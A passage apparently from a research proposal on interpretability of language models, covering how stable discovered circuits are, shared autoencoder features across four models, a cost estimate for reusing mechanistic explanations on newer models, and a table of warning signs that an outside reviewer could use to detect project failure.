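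Li and Subramani also compared two methods of finding circuits on the same task. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average overlap between the two methods' circuits was 0.23, which is what two circuits of 100 components would have if they shared about 37. When one of the methods was used on two different tasks, the circuits had an overlap of 0.56, or about 72 shared components. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani didn't test whether circuits carry over between models, but a circuit that depends so much on how researchers look for it is a poor candidate for carrying over.

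*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. It trained one set of features for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model had its own translation into and out of the shared features. The shared set accounted for 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activity as separate autoencoders did. On the same text, a shared feature's activity was also much more similar across models than the activity of features matched after training separate autoencoders. Earlier attempts at matching had paired only a minority of features.

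The team could then attach a new model by training only its translation, keeping the features and their labels fixed, which could save a lot of naming. However, the training rewarded the models for sharing features, so it produced some of the agreement itself. The four models were also small and similar in size. And two models could share a feature for Texas but use it differently when answering a question about Dallas, so the team would have to retest each account.

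How much an old account saves depends on how often it still works. Suppose it takes two hours to rerun the existing interventions on a new model, and ten to replace an account that fails. If a share *t* of the accounts still work, the average is:

hours per behaviour = 2 + 10 × (1 − t)

If 80% of the accounts still work, the average is four hours per account. If 40% work, it is eight hours, which saves only a fifth of the labour. Below 20%, starting again would be quicker. The plan therefore includes a test of 50 accounts on a newer model before the second scale-up, and at least 20 must work. If fewer do, the board should consider closing the project or studying a shorter list of behaviours across several models.

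Even if most of the accounts fail, the list of behaviours, the software and the checkers' experience would still be useful. Chen and colleagues' training methods worked on larger models than those the agents had used, which suggests that a method can carry over even when nobody knows whether the mechanism does. But a funder who mainly wants reusable methods could get them from the pilot and first scale-up, for much less than the full cost.

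### How an outside reviewer could spot failure

A project can publish impressive totals for a long time while it fails. If the number of accepted accounts rises from 500 to 2,000 while the pass rate falls from 60% to 20%, the team has gone from 300 good accounts to 400 and added 1,400 bad ones. A reviewer should look at the monthly records for signs like these:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
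| The pass rate on random samples falls as the number of accounts rises | Checkers are accepting weaker work to meet a target |
| Hours per accepted account rise, or the team stops reporting them | The early behaviours were easier, or the methods don't scale |
| Switching off the components in one account does as much damage to unrelated behaviours | The account describes parts that the model uses for almost everything |
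| Few of the features in the accounts recur when the team retrains its autoencoder | The explanations depend on one training run |
| A second language model predicts the interventions equally well | Looking inside the model has added little |
| People overturn many decisions in the sample of automated checks | The team will have to repeat work it has counted as finished |
| The team asks to change the list or the pass mark after seeing results | The original test is going badly |

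Some of these signs can have innocent causes. Hours may rise for a few months because new checkers are still learning, and it may be right to drop a badly written behaviour from the list. The reviewer should ask for the records behind the change and repeat a few of the checks. Rechecking twenty accounts at ten hours each would take 200 hours, or about seven weeks for one person at the plan's working rate, and anyone with a copy of the model could do it.
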